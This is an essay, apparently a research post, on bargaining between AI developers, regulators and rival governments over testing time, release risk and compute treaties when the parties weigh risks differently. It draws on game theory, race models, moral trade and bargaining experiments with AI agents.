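Common weights matter more when the parties decide separately. Suppose the developer and the public body each set the testing time for one of two similar models, after promising to consider the other's interests. The developer uses *c* = 2 and tests its model for 1 month. The public body uses *c* = 6 and requires 9 months for the other model. Over the two models, the developer gets 11 + 3 = 14 units and the public gets 1 + 3 = 4.

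If both had used *c* = 4, each model would have had 4 months of testing. The public would still have got 4 units, but the developer would have got 16, 2 more than with different weights. Treutlein proves more generally that when payoffs from separate decisions add up and trade-offs vary smoothly, all the parties have to maximise the same weighted sum to reach a Pareto-optimal result.

This argument does need common weights, but they don't have to be morally correct. Using *c* = 2 for both models would also avoid waste, giving the developer 22 units and the public 2. So would *c* = 6, giving each of them 6 units. The parties would still have to negotiate over *c*, and they would want different values for the same reason they want different testing times.

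### Can culture supply the weights?

The economist Ken Binmore thinks people already share a way to compare gains, at least within a culture. In *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (2009), he agrees with Harsanyi that rational ethics would have little content if nobody could compare different people's utilities. He explains in *The Origins of Fair Play* (2007) where the comparisons might come from.

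Binmore begins with two foragers who don't know which of them will find food tomorrow. They can insure each other against hunger by agreeing to share, and each has to consider the agreement both as the lucky one and as the unlucky one. Binmore suggests that evolution extended this ability into a general sense of fairness. People judge an arrangement by asking what they would agree to if they didn't know which person in it they would be, a thought experiment that the philosopher John Rawls called the original position.

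To make that judgement, people have to compare one person's gains with another's. Within a family, the rate of comparison depends on kinship, so evolution should lead people to count a full cousin's reproductive success as one-eighth of their own. For strangers, people pick up rates by unconsciously imitating those they admire. Binmore calls these rates *social indices* and attributes them to social evolution. On this account, the developer and the public body would not need to negotiate *c*, because they would have learned it growing up.

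In the testing example, *c* is the developer's social index if the public's is set to 1. A higher index gets the developer a larger share under the egalitarian rule, which makes each side's gain proportional to its index, but less under the utilitarian rule, which divides each side's gain by that side's index before adding the gains.

Binmore argues that people arrive at the utilitarian rule if an outside power enforces the agreement, and at the egalitarian rule if the agreement has to be self-enforcing. With a shared *c* of 6, they would agree to 9 months of testing if a state can compel both sides, but only 2.5 months if nobody can. He doubts that real governments count as outside powers, because officials have interests of their own.

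He means the theory to explain how people settle everyday problems, such as who goes through a door first or who gives way in traffic, and he writes that our sense of fairness did not evolve for the problems of a nation state. He also expects social indices to differ between cultures, and even between contexts within one culture. American and Chinese negotiators could therefore both habitually imagine themselves in each other's place and still use different values of *c*.

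The economist Paul Seabright (2006) doubts the evolutionary story itself. In *The evolution of fairness norms*, he points out that Binmore assumes people care only about themselves and their relatives. Such people would cooperate with strangers only if others watched them closely and punished cheating. But people in such close contact could simply have bargained, and anyone held back by a sense of fairness would have lost out to tougher bargainers. If people watched each other less closely, cheating would have made many kinds of cooperation impossible.

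Seabright considers one possible solution, that a single witness might be enough to deter cheating, while bargaining over the rules might require everyone to be present. He finds this unlikely, because the witness would also need to fear punishment for doing nothing, and a group could agree on its rules at occasional meetings. He thinks people instead evolved a real tendency to repay kindness and punish cheating, even when doing so leaves them somewhat worse off. This would change Binmore's explanation of how fairness evolved, but people could still share social indices today.

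Shared indices might also be unjust. Binmore accepts that they reflect a society's existing distribution of power, and he sees fairness as a way to settle on a balance of power rather than a substitute for power. If people give technology companies a favourable index because they are used to deferring to such companies, a deal based on it would seem fair to both sides, but a critic could still reject the index. Binmore replies that people will not consent to a reform that seems unfair by their own customs, so reformers have to start from the standards people already have.

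### How risk aversion changes the deal

Negotiators who use Nash's solution don't need any of these indices, but each party's attitude to risk still affects the result. Richard Kihlstrom, Alvin Roth and David Schmeidler proved in 1981 that a party gets a worse deal when it becomes more risk-averse, if the deals themselves involve no risk. The same is true of the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

The public body in the example considers a guaranteed 3 months of testing as good as a 50% chance of 12 months and a 50% chance of no deal. A more cautious body, whose utility is the fourth root of *m*, would give up the same gamble for about three weeks of testing. If this body took the first one's place, Nash's solution would fall from 4 months to 2.4 and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution from 4.6 to 3.3, because a party concedes more the more it fears that the talks will collapse.

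Roth and Uriel Rothblum showed in 1982 that this can reverse when a deal may turn out worse than no deal, as a deal over dangerous AI easily could. Suppose an untested model has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and each month of testing removes one-twelfth of that risk. The public counts a successful release as a gain of 1, a catastrophe as a loss of *L* and no release as 0. The developer still cares only about delay.

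If *L* is 4, the public's acceptable risk level is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. Its expected utility from *m* months of testing is *m*/12, and Nash's solution is 6 months, which leaves a 10% risk. If *L* is 9, the acceptable risk level is 10% and the expected utility is (*m* − 6)/6. Nash's solution is then 9 months, which leaves a 5% risk. The public body that gives catastrophe more weight gets a longer test because it has less to gain from a deal and so can more easily refuse one.

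The public body loses this advantage if the developer can release the model without a deal. Suppose the public body has no veto and instead offers the developer government contracts worth 12 units, at no cost to itself, for agreeing to a period of testing. The developer's gain from a deal is again 12 − *m*. The public's gain is the reduction in risk, *m*/60, multiplied by 1 + *L*. A higher *L* multiplies all the public's possible gains by the same factor, so Nash's solution is 6 months whatever *L* is. A strict acceptable risk level thus helps the public in this example only if the public body can block the release, which regulators cannot do under a voluntary review.

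### Responsible development and "most people"

Some arguments about cooperation on AI depend on a shared standard even though they contain no bargaining solution. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), then at OpenAI, argue in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that competition can lead companies to invest less in safety than they would all prefer. The researchers call development responsible if its risks are at levels "most people would consider tolerable", given the severity of the harms, and if the evidence behind the risk estimates is also acceptable.

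This definition requires a common standard of value, but it doesn't require everyone to have the same values. Suppose 40% of people would accept a risk of up to 10%, another 30% up to 1%, and the remaining 30% only up to 0.1%. The highest risk that most people would accept is then 1%. The strictest 30% are outvoted, and counting each person's limit equally is a decision about whose views matter. The definition is also hard to apply because surveys have not measured people's actual limits.

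The analysis of cooperation in the same paper needs much less agreement. Each company compares its own payoffs from being careful and being careless, given how likely it thinks the other is to be careful. Suppose a company values careful development by both companies at 4, being the only careful one at 0, being the only careless one at 3, and carelessness by both at 2. If *p* is the chance that the other company is careful, being careful is worthwhile when

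4*p* > 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*),

which means when *p* is above two-thirds. Multiplying all of this company's payoffs by ten would change nothing. A company more worried about catastrophe might value carelessness by both at 0 instead of 2, and it would then be careful at any *p* above zero. These two companies could cooperate without agreeing on how bad a catastrophe would be. They only need to agree on what counts as being careful, such as a 4-month test, and to trust each other enough.

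Askell and colleagues do add payoffs together at one point. They note that when cooperation raises the companies' total payoff but leaves one of them worse off, the companies are more likely to cooperate if they can redistribute the gains. This argument needs no interpersonal weights if the payoffs are in money, because the company that gains can compensate the other, but a total of utilities would be meaningless without a value of *c*.

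The paper also compares the level of safety that competition produces with the level that is best for society. The latter depends on interpersonal weights, because delay costs companies money while accidents also harm the public. But if every company would prefer all of them to be more careful, they have reason to cooperate even if nobody can agree on what level is best for society.

### Treaties and a shared fear of AI

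*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) depends more on shared beliefs. Finke asks when the NATO countries and China should relax an agreed limit on the computing power used to train AI. He assumes they consider the risk from AI comparable to that of nuclear war in the 1960s and have similar beliefs about how much unrestricted AI would speed up economic growth. In support, he points out that leading AI figures from the United States and China signed a statement in 2023 comparing the two risks. He also expects governments willing to negotiate such a treaty to share this view.

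The second reason is sounder than the first, since scientists and executives don't speak for their governments. But a government that isn't very worried about AI might still join the talks to slow down a rival or to avoid blame for refusing.

Even if the governments share these beliefs, they may accept different levels of risk. Finke reports that President Kennedy put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to nuclear war at one in three or higher. Two governments could agree on an estimate like that for AI and still differ in how much growth they would give up to lower the risk.

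Finke uses the assumption to rank the aims of a rule for relaxing the limit. He puts accuracy first, meaning that the rule should track the real danger. Protecting national sovereignty, making compliance easy to verify and following precedent rank lower, and he says they matter less to governments that strongly believe in the risk. A government that considered AI fairly safe might put sovereignty first, so the ranking depends on the shared belief.

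His proposed procedure depends less on it. He expects governments to differ in how strongly they believe in the risk, and in how much they think mass unemployment matters compared with AI systems that escape control. As one option, he considers letting a council of experts forecast the chance of catastrophe over, say, 25 years. But the governments might be more or less cautious than the council, and so disagree with it about when to lift the restrictions.

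Finke therefore recommends a new organisation that would propose conditions for relaxing the limit, and governments would have to accept them. If they couldn't agree within five years, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. This procedure can work without common values or beliefs, but it doesn't treat strict and lenient governments equally. An extension also needs agreement, so a government willing to accept more risk can end the restrictions by refusing every proposal until the treaty expires.

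## How differing weights block or break an agreement

Parties can bargain without weighing risks and benefits alike, but differing weights can still prevent a deal. Sometimes there is no deal that both sides prefer to walking away. Sometimes there are several, but the parties can't agree on one. Even after signing an agreement, a party may find that it gains more by breaking it.

### When no deal suits both sides

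If the safest achievable release carries a 1% risk of catastrophe, it falls within the developer's acceptable risk of 10% but exceeds the regulator's 0.1%. If success is worth one unit to each, the release is again worth 0.90 to the developer and −9 to the regulator, whose expected loss from catastrophe is 9.99. The regulator will agree only if success is worth at least 9.99/0.99 units to it, or about ten times the original benefit.

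Compensation can cover the shortfall if money makes up for the harm and the developer has enough to offer. Suppose each side would gain $100 billion from a success and both also measure their losses in dollars. The regulator then needs $900 billion to break even, but the developer expects to gain only $90 billion, so no payment leaves both better off. The developer could afford the payment only if its stake were more than ten times the regulator's. In the earlier example where the developer kept 90% of the gain, $20 billion was enough because the public expected to lose only $8.2 billion.

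The developer may do better to spend the money on safety. Cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth one unit, or $100 billion, to this regulator, but only $1 billion to the developer. If nobody can get the risk below 1%, though, only payment is left, and for some losses there is no one to pay. If the regulator counts the loss as 999 units because of people not yet born, those people cannot be compensated if they never exist.

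Rival governments may not believe each other's promises to pay. Stafford and Trager, in *The IAEA Solution* (2022), model a technology race in which the leader wants the laggard to stop. If the leader pays in instalments, it has no reason to keep paying once the laggard is too far behind to catch up, and the laggard can foresee this. If the leader pays everything at once, the laggard can take the money and keep racing.

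Sharing technology can work where payment fails, because it keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader cheats. Stafford and Trager compare this to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries that give up nuclear weapons get help with civilian nuclear power. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons but only nine have, though this is partly because nuclear-armed allies protect some of the others. When the rewards for coming first are high, rivals in the model can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large. American proposals on AI, such as Amodei's proposal for export controls on chips, often aim to widen the gap instead.

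### When both sides want to be fair

Talks can also fail when several deals would benefit both sides. Suppose two companies each train an AI system to negotiate for them, and the systems must choose between two technical standards. As in the earlier example, the companies get 4 and 1 under the first standard and 2 each under the second, but here they get nothing if their systems choose differently. If one system is utilitarian and picks the first standard, while the other is egalitarian and picks the second, both companies get nothing, even though each system followed a defensible principle.

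Under Nash's solution, the systems would instead toss a coin between the two standards. The companies would then get 3 and 1.5 on average, and the product of those payoffs is 4.5, compared with 4 for either standard alone. The rules disagree because the payoffs are uneven. If the payoffs were 3 and 2 under one standard and 2 and 3 under the other, every rule that treats the companies impartially would select the coin toss. Developers and publics rarely face such symmetrical choices.

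Stastny and colleagues tested the problem with small AI agents that learned by playing repeated games. They trained agents in pairs and then matched agents from different pairs. Two of the games, including a repeated prisoner's dilemma, had one obvious way to cooperate, and the newly matched agents usually found it.

The other two were bargaining games. In one, the agents chose repeatedly between the two standards. In the other, they moved around a grid collecting coins. Always collecting the shared coins together gave the largest total but favoured one agent, so a more equal split meant letting the other take some extra coins for itself. In both games, agents that had not trained together did slightly worse than training partners when they followed the same fairness rule, and much worse when their rules differed. In the coin game, agents also mistook a different idea of fairness for cheating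 and punished it.

Stastny and colleagues then tested *norm-adaptive* agents, which have a list of acceptable rules instead of just one. When such an agent notices its partner following another rule, it picks again from its list, and it punishes only behaviour it still considers cheating. Cooperation improved significantly in both bargaining games, even when only one agent was adaptive. In the game with two standards, payoffs came close to the best achievable, and agents failed to coordinate only when their lists had no rule in common.

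But a flexible agent is easy to exploit. If it accepts both rules and its partner accepts only one, they always end up with the partner's rule. The table gives long-run average payoffs, leaving out the rounds the agents lose before they match.

| | Second company flexible | Second company insists on equality |
|---|---|---|
| First company flexible | 3 and 1.5 | 2 and 2 |
| First company insists on the largest total | 4 and 1 | 0 and 0 |

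Insisting is the better choice for either company if it thinks the chance that the other will insist is below one in three. If both think so, they both insist and get nothing.

More capable systems could face the same problem. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (June 2026) describes AI agents that can make binding commitments before they negotiate. If one commits to taking at least 50% of a resource and the other to taking 70%, they cannot agree, and each falls back on its outside option, which could mean starting a conflict. The agents can also make conditional commitments, such as demanding everything from a partner who would give in and half from anyone else. This avoids some clashes, but they must still decide how and when to commit without being sure what the other will do.

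### What language models and people do

Evidence from language models is mixed. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 high-stakes scenarios, each built on one of six simple games. The models failed to choose the socially best action in 39% of cases. In Battle of the Sexes, the game most like the choice between two standards, they succeeded 47% of the time on average, while two players tossing separate coins would match about half the time. The best model, Claude 4.5 Opus, reached 68%. Newer models have since replaced many of those tested.

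The models failed because they had trouble agreeing on one of two equally good outcomes, not because fairness rules clashed. Cobben and colleagues used only symmetric games, and the utilitarian, egalitarian and Nash rules recommended the same outcomes in 90% of the scenarios, including every Battle of the Sexes scenario. Choosing between equally good outcomes is an easier problem than the one Stastny and colleagues studied.

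Discussion may help parties with differing weights reach agreement. In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026) had two language-model agents negotiate hospital triage over three rounds. Neither agent's own allocation was ethically adequate, but their joint allocation could meet fairness criteria that neither would have met alone. The better-aligned agents restored access for marginalised groups without fully changing a biased partner's position. These agents could argue and compromise, unlike the agents choosing between two standards.

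Language models may also accept offers too readily to defend a strict limit on risk. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compared people, language models and agents programmed to maximise their gains in the same trading game. The programmed agents often rejected offers, people made concessions partly out of fairness, and the language models accepted most offers. A regulator represented by such a model would seldom see talks break down, but might often concede too much.

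People tend to judge fairness in their own favour. In a 1995 experiment, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues asked pairs of people to settle a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident. Both members of a pair read the same documents, and delay cost them both money. Among pairs who were told their sides before reading, 28% failed to settle, compared with 6% of pairs who were told afterwards.

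Developers and regulators know which side they are on before they read the evidence. In the game with two standards, the first company gets twice as much under the utilitarian rule as under the egalitarian one, so its executives may come to believe sincerely that the total is what matters. Their interests would have produced this belief, but an outsider could easily mistake it for an independent difference in values.

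### Why bargainers exaggerate

Stastny and colleagues assumed that each agent knew the other's payoffs, which they note is often unrealistic because people have reasons not to disclose their preferences honestly. In 1983, the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that such private information can prevent beneficial trades. They considered a buyer and a seller who each know only their own valuation, when it is uncertain whether a trade would benefit both. If both are free to walk away and no outsider subsidises them, no procedure can guarantee that they trade whenever both would gain.

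Suppose a developer needs a public body's consent to release a model and can pay for it. The developer's gain and the payment that would make up for the public's expected harm could each be anything from nothing to $100 billion, with every amount equally likely. The developer writes down an offer, and the public body writes down a demand. If the offer is at least as high as the demand, the release goes ahead and the developer pays the amount halfway between them.

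Suppose the public body puts the risk of a catastrophe at 1% and the loss from one at $4.5 trillion, so its expected harm is $45 billion. It also expects the developer to make low offers. In the standard solution to this game, the developer offers two-thirds of its gain plus $8.3 billion, so its offers range from $8.3 billion to $75 billion.

| Demand | Chance of a deal | Average profit if there is a deal | Expected profit |
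|---|---|---|---|
| $45 billion (honest) | 45% | $7.5 billion | $3.4 billion |
| $55 billion (exaggerated) | 30% | $15 billion | $4.5 billion |

The public body does better by demanding $55 billion, which it can justify by describing the catastrophe as a $5.5 trillion loss. If the developer would really gain $60 billion, its offer of $48.3 billion falls short and the talks collapse, even though a release would have left the two sides $15 billion to share.

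In this example, the two sides agree only if the developer's gain exceeds the public's harm by at least $25 billion. A release would be worthwhile in half of all cases, but the two sides reach a deal in only 28%. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other voluntary procedure would produce larger average gains without a subsidy.

The theorem does not apply when everyone knows that a deal is worthwhile. If the developer certainly gains at least $60 billion and the harm is certainly below $50 billion, a fixed price of $55 billion always works and neither side can change it by exaggerating. Parties negotiating over AI rarely have that certainty, because they disagree about both the benefits and the risk.

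A negotiator can benefit from exaggerating how heavily it weighs a risk, even when no money changes hands. In the earlier talks over testing, a public body that weighed a catastrophe at 4 times the gain got 6 months under Nash's solution, and one that weighed it at 9 times the gain got 9 months. The first body would therefore benefit from claiming the higher weight.

A party can also gain by pretending to worry less about risk than it does. In Stafford and Trager's model, the leader shares technology because it believes the laggard would otherwise race. A laggard that seems unafraid of catastrophe makes its threat to race more believable, whatever its leaders think in private.

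Such incentives also hurt honest negotiators. A regulator with a real limit of 0.1% can't prove it just by stating it, because a regulator with a limit of 1% might say the same. The developer may then hold out for a concession that the regulator will never make.

### When an offer makes things worse

Some people won't put a price on certain values, which psychologists call *protected* or *sacred*. In 2007, Jeremy Ginges and colleagues reported experiments in which Israeli settlers, Palestinian refugees and Palestinian students judged hypothetical peace deals over issues that many of them considered sacred. Some versions of a deal added a material benefit, while in others the opposing side made a symbolic compromise over one of its own sacred values.

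The material benefit increased violent opposition to the deal among people who considered the issue sacred, while the symbolic compromise reduced it. People who didn't consider the issue sacred opposed the deal less when it offered them more, which is closer to what an economist would expect.

Nobody seems to have run a similar experiment on AI risk, but some positions in the debate resemble protected values. Häggström's demand for worldwide consent before anyone builds superintelligence concerns who has the right to take the risk, so a larger share of the profits would not meet it. To someone who believes that no company may gamble with other people's lives, the $20 billion payment in the earlier example could look like a bribe. By analogy with Ginges's results, the developer might make more progress by giving up something that mattered to it, such as its claim to decide alone when to release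 a model. Vague praise for democratic choice would probably help less, because the developer would be giving up little.

The result may not carry over to AI negotiations. The people in Ginges's experiments had lived for years with a violent conflict over land and identity, while most people have thought about AI catastrophe only briefly, if at all. The deals were hypothetical, and the researchers measured outrage and support for violence rather than how negotiators behave.

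AI risk also involves probabilities, which may make compromise easier. In 2000, Jonathan Baron and Sarah Leshner found that people who claimed to hold an absolute value often accepted a trade-off when the harm was small or unlikely. Someone who says that no benefit could justify human extinction may still accept a one-in-a-billion chance of it. If so, the risk she will accept is very low but not zero, and negotiators could look for a deal by lowering the risk.

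Negotiators may find it hard to tell a protected value from a high price. A hard bargainer becomes friendlier as offers rise, while someone with a protected value may become angrier. But a hard bargainer who knows this can pretend to be outraged.

### When cheating on a treaty pays

Parties that reach an agreement still have to keep it, and their values affect how tempting it is to cheat. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) study treaties that governments could enforce partly through AI chips. A secure processor on each chip would prove what the chip had been doing or block forbidden uses.

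Aarne and Petrie set the value of continued cooperation at 1. If one side cheats, the other eventually finds out and abandons the treaty too, which starts a race. The race ends in catastrophe with probability *d*. If it doesn't, the side that cheated wins with probability *w*, and it values winning at *V*. Aarne and Petrie count both defeat and catastrophe as zero, so cheating is worth *V* × (1 − *d*) × *w* on average. The treaty is stable if this is less than 1 for both sides, which means that *w* must stay below

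1 / (*V* × (1 − *d*)).

They suggest 1.5 for *V* and 10% for *d*. The limit is then 1/1.35, or about 74%, so a side gains by cheating only if it is at least that confident of winning. The 1.5 is a compromise. Governments that valued territory and resources in proportion to their size might put *V* between 2 and 10, while governments content with their present position would put it close to 1.

For a government that values winning at 3, the limit falls to 37%. Faster inspections can't solve this, because even if inspectors caught every violation at once, the cheater would still have about a 50% chance of winning the resulting race between equals. A treaty between this government and one with a *V* of 1.5 would be unstable even though the second government would not want to cheat.

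Different beliefs could make the treaty stable again. If the government with a *V* of 3 thought that a race had more than a one-in-three chance of ending in catastrophe, it would not cheat for a 50% chance of winning. Aarne and Petrie also write that cooperation is stable at any odds of winning if *d*, the chance of catastrophe, is above 1/*V*, but by their formula the threshold is 1 − 1/*V*, or 67% for a *V* of 3. At a *d* of 40%, a side that was certain to win if it avoided catastrophe could expect 1.8 from cheating, compared with 1 from cooperating.

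Aarne and Petrie suggest that a laggard could also offer concessions to persuade a leader to join. If concessions doubled the value of cooperation for the government with a *V* of 3, the limit would return to 74%. But the laggard would have to know how much the leader values winning, and a leader who expected concessions would have reason to exaggerate it.

Aarne and Petrie admit that defeat by a rival is probably better than extinction. If a government values defeat at 0.5 instead of zero, with a *V* of 1.5 and a *d* of 10%, the limit falls from 74% to 61%, because the government loses less if its cheating fails. In this model, a government less afraid of its rival is more tempted to break the treaty. But the model only covers cases where the other side keeps the treaty until it discovers the cheating. When neither side can count on that, fear of the rival's victory becomes a reason to race.

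The design of the treaty also affects *w*. If chips only report what they do, the other side can respond quickly to a violation, which keeps *w* close to 50%. But both sides then have many unrestricted chips, so the treaty could collapse into a very fast race. If the chips themselves block forbidden uses, cheating is harder, but a government that gets around the block has a bigger advantage because its rivals' chips are still restricted. A government that values winning highly would have more reason to look for a way around it.

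### Races between rivals with different fears

Models of AI races usually represent the fear of a rival's victory with a number called *enmity*. An enmity of 0.4 means that a team considers another team's victory 40% as bad as a disaster (*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, 2021). In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) found that more enmity between teams can increase the danger of a disaster, especially when taking risks matters more than skill.

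Stafford, Trager and Dafoe use a similar measure in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), where rivals can deploy a technology before they understand it or wait until they know more. In their model, higher enmity either raises the risk or leaves it unchanged. The most dangerous player is often a laggard close enough to win by cutting corners on safety but likely to lose otherwise. A laggard much further behind gives up, and one who doesn't mind losing has little reason to take that risk.

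All three models give every player the same enmity. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), another model of an AI race, leaves differences in the cost of ruin to future research. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) also leave differing beliefs about that cost to future research, but their formulas allow a simple comparison of countries with different values.

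The paper models two countries that each choose whether to pause or race towards superintelligence. A safe victory is worth 1 and a safe defeat is worth 1 − *W*, so a country with a *W* of 1 gets nothing from a safe defeat. The harm from a catastrophe is *C*. Catastrophe happens 15% of the time if the winner raced and never if the winner paused. A country is more likely to win if it races while the other pauses. If the two are equally capable, its chance rises from 50% to 68% under one of the paper's settings for technological uncertainty.

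Suppose a country's *W* and *C* are both 1. If its rival pauses, pausing is worth 0.5 to it and racing 0.68 × (0.85 − 0.15), or about 0.48, so it pauses. If its rival races, racing is worth 0.28 and pausing 0.22, so it races. More generally, a country in this position pauses alongside a pausing rival if *C* is at least 1.76*W* − 1. It pauses even when its rival races if *C* is at least 3.16*W* − 1.

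Each country's choice depends on its own *W* and *C*, so the formulas still apply when the countries differ. If *W* is 1 for both countries, the two thresholds for *C* are 0.76 and 2.16.

| *C* for country A | *C* for country B | Stable outcome | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Both pause if they trust each other, otherwise both race | 0% or 15% |
| 0.5 | 1 | Both race | 15% |
| 0.5 | 3 | A races and B pauses | 10% |
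| 1 | 3 | Both pause | 0% |

In the second row, country B would pause if A did, but A is less concerned about catastrophe, so both race. In the third row, B is worried enough to pause alone, which cuts the risk of catastrophe by a third but raises A's chance of winning to 68%.

Differences in how bad each country thinks a rival's victory would be can have the same effect. Suppose both countries have a *C* of 0.7 and a *W* of 0.9. They could both pause, since their *C* is above the threshold for pausing together, which is about 0.58. If one country comes to see defeat as worth nothing, its *W* rises to 1 and its threshold to 0.76, even though both countries still fear catastrophe equally. That country now races whatever the other does, and the other races in response.

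These values of *C* are lower than those in the earlier examples. The developer that accepts a risk of up to 10% has a *C* of 9, meaning it counts the loss as 9 times the gain. It would pause in every row of the table, because the 15% risk is above its limit. If governments with equal capabilities race anyway, they may believe the risk is much lower than 15%, or they may care much more about winning than this developer does.

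Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because people increasingly see uncontrolled AI as dangerous. They cite open letters, opinion polls and the creation of government safety institutes since 2023. These are signs of concern, but they don't measure how much a government would give up to avoid a catastrophe. The table also suggests that it matters which country becomes more concerned. If *C* rises from 1 to 3 in country B and stays at 0.5 in country A, the outcome changes from a race between them to a pause by B alone.

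An experiment suggests that values may matter less than the state of the race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Their early choices, their opponent's behaviour and the fear of falling behind mattered, but the data did not support a role for their attitude to risk.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a similar game for language models. A safe choice moves a company forward by 1 step and an unsafe choice by 1.5, and the race lasts 9 rounds on average. At the end, the leader wins a prize, but a company that made unsafe choices may lose everything it has earned. The loss falls only on that company. An AI catastrophe would also hit the rival that had made safe choices, so people's attitudes to risk could matter either more or less when the disaster is shared.

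## How differing values can make a deal easier

Two parties that care about different things can both gain if each concedes what matters less to it. They can also reach a deal because their forecasts differ, since each expects its own to be right. Both forecasts cannot be right, so the gains from that kind of deal may not be real.

### Trading one issue for another

Suppose a developer and a government are negotiating over when to release a model and how many of its test results to publish. The developer wants a fast release and secrecy, while the government wants a slow release and full disclosure. Each divides 100 points between the two issues according to how much it cares about them. The developer gives 70 points to the release date and 30 to the publication of results, and the government does the reverse.

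Suppose the release date is worth 70 points to a developer and 30 to a government, while disclosure is worth 30 to the developer and 70 to the government. If they meet halfway on both issues, each gets 35 + 15 = 50 points. If the developer gets the release date it wants and the government gets full disclosure, each gets 70. Both prefer the trade, so nobody has to decide how the developer's points compare with the government's.

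If both had put 70 points on the release date, the trade would have given the developer 70 and the government only 30. Any other deal would also have split 100 points between them, so no trade could have made both better off.

The two sides may still haggle over how to split the gain. Once the developer has its release date, it could also ask to keep some results secret. The government would still do better than by meeting halfway if the developer withheld less than two-sevenths of the results, and at that limit the developer would get almost 79 points. The developer can push for this by hiding its priorities. If it claims to care equally about both issues, the trade seems to give it only 50 points, the same as meeting halfway, so it can demand some secrecy too.

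The points can simply be added only if the issues are independent. Suppose a fast release made disclosure half as useful to the government, because people would read the results after the model was in use. The trade would then give the government 35 points, and it would refuse.

Legislators often trade across issues. An independent senator with the deciding vote may support several of the government's main bills in return for the one policy she cares about most. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) uses this as one of its practical examples of how people with conflicting moral views can cooperate.

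### Moral trade

Ord defines moral trade as trade "made possible by differences in the parties' moral views". In his main example, Victoria is a vegetarian because she wants to reduce animal suffering. Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty and doesn't think animals matter morally. They agree that Paul will stop eating meat if Victoria gives 1% of her income to fight poverty. Both think the deal makes the world better, though neither has changed the other's mind.

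Even people on opposite sides of an issue can trade. Suppose Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun control charity. Their donations would roughly cancel out, so they agree to give the money to Oxfam instead. This can work even if each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective. Each would see the two original donations as worth a net $500 to their own cause, and would prefer giving $2,000 to Oxfam if a dollar there does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar for their cause. An AI company and a safety group that planned to spend equal sums lobbying on opposite sides of a bill could similarly agree to fund safety research instead.

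Some trades take more than one round. Imagine two research institutes, one worried mainly about biological weapons and the other about losing control of AI. Working alone, each achieves 10 units of what it values. If they join forces on one institute's project, that institute gets 16 units and the other gets 8, so the other would refuse. If they take turns choosing the project, each averages 12. When there is only time for one project, Ord suggests tossing a coin, or having the institute whose project they choose redirect some of its money to the other's cause.

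### Trust and threats

Ord considers lack of trust the main practical obstacle to moral trade, because each side needs to know that the other is keeping its promise. Regular checks can help, as can deposits that a party loses if it cheats. If a developer could save $5 million by secretly skipping a promised test, and inspectors would catch it one time in ten, a deposit of more than $50 million would make cheating unprofitable on average. Someone who thinks breaking a promise is wrong whatever the consequences is also a safer partner than someone who would break it whenever that seemed to do more good.

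Each side also needs to know that the other would not have done the same thing anyway. Ord calls this counterfactual trust. For example, a government that had offered OpenAI a concession for delaying GPT-6.1 Astra would have gained nothing, because the company delayed the model anyway. Contracts are little help, because courts can check what a company did but not what it would have done. Long agreements make the problem worse, because it is harder to predict what a company would otherwise be doing in five years than in one.

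Offers can also encourage bad behaviour. Ord gives the example of someone who starts eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop. In talks about AI, a developer might threaten a reckless release that it doesn't want, so that the government will pay to prevent it. The threat worsens the government's disagreement point, and the payment at best puts the government back where it was.

Ord replies that people would stop making offers if they were convinced the offers made things worse overall. But once a developer has made its announcement, paying may look better than risking a catastrophe, even to a government that wishes it had never offered to pay anyone. To deter such threats, a government would need to convince developers in advance that it will refuse to pay.

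A deal can hurt outsiders even when both parties are sincere. If the government allows a fast release in exchange for disclosure, people who live with the model's risks may think it gave up the wrong thing. Ord accepts that moral trades can make the world worse by outsiders' standards, though he expects many trades to make it better by those standards.

### Contingent deals and shared AI systems

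Parties with different forecasts can make a contingent deal, one whose terms depend on what happens. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) worked out what this means for an AI system that acts for two owners. He hoped that countries able to agree on a shared system would be less likely to race to build separate ones.

*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) illustrates the idea with a robot that has to divide a cake. Alice and Bob each value a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30, or 27. Both prefer this to half a cake, even though neither cares about the colour.

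A robot that followed Harsanyi's rule and maximised a fixed weighted sum of their utilities could not carry out this deal, because the colour doesn't affect how much anyone enjoys the cake. Critch proved that a system is Pareto-optimal for owners with different beliefs only if, at every step, it chooses the action that maximises

*w*₁ × *P*₁ × *E*₁ + *w*₂ × *P*₂ × *E*₂.

Here *w*₁ is the first owner's starting weight, and *P*₁ is the probability that this owner's beliefs gave to everything the system has observed so far. *E*₁ is how well the action serves the first owner, judged by that owner's beliefs. The other three terms are defined the same way for the second owner.

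Suppose the developer puts the risk of a release at 1% and the government puts it at 20%. The system uses 1% to calculate the release's value to the developer and 20% to calculate its value to the government. Over time, it gives more priority to whichever owner's beliefs better predict what it observes. If the owners have the same beliefs, *P*₁ and *P*₂ are always equal and the formula reduces to Harsanyi's.

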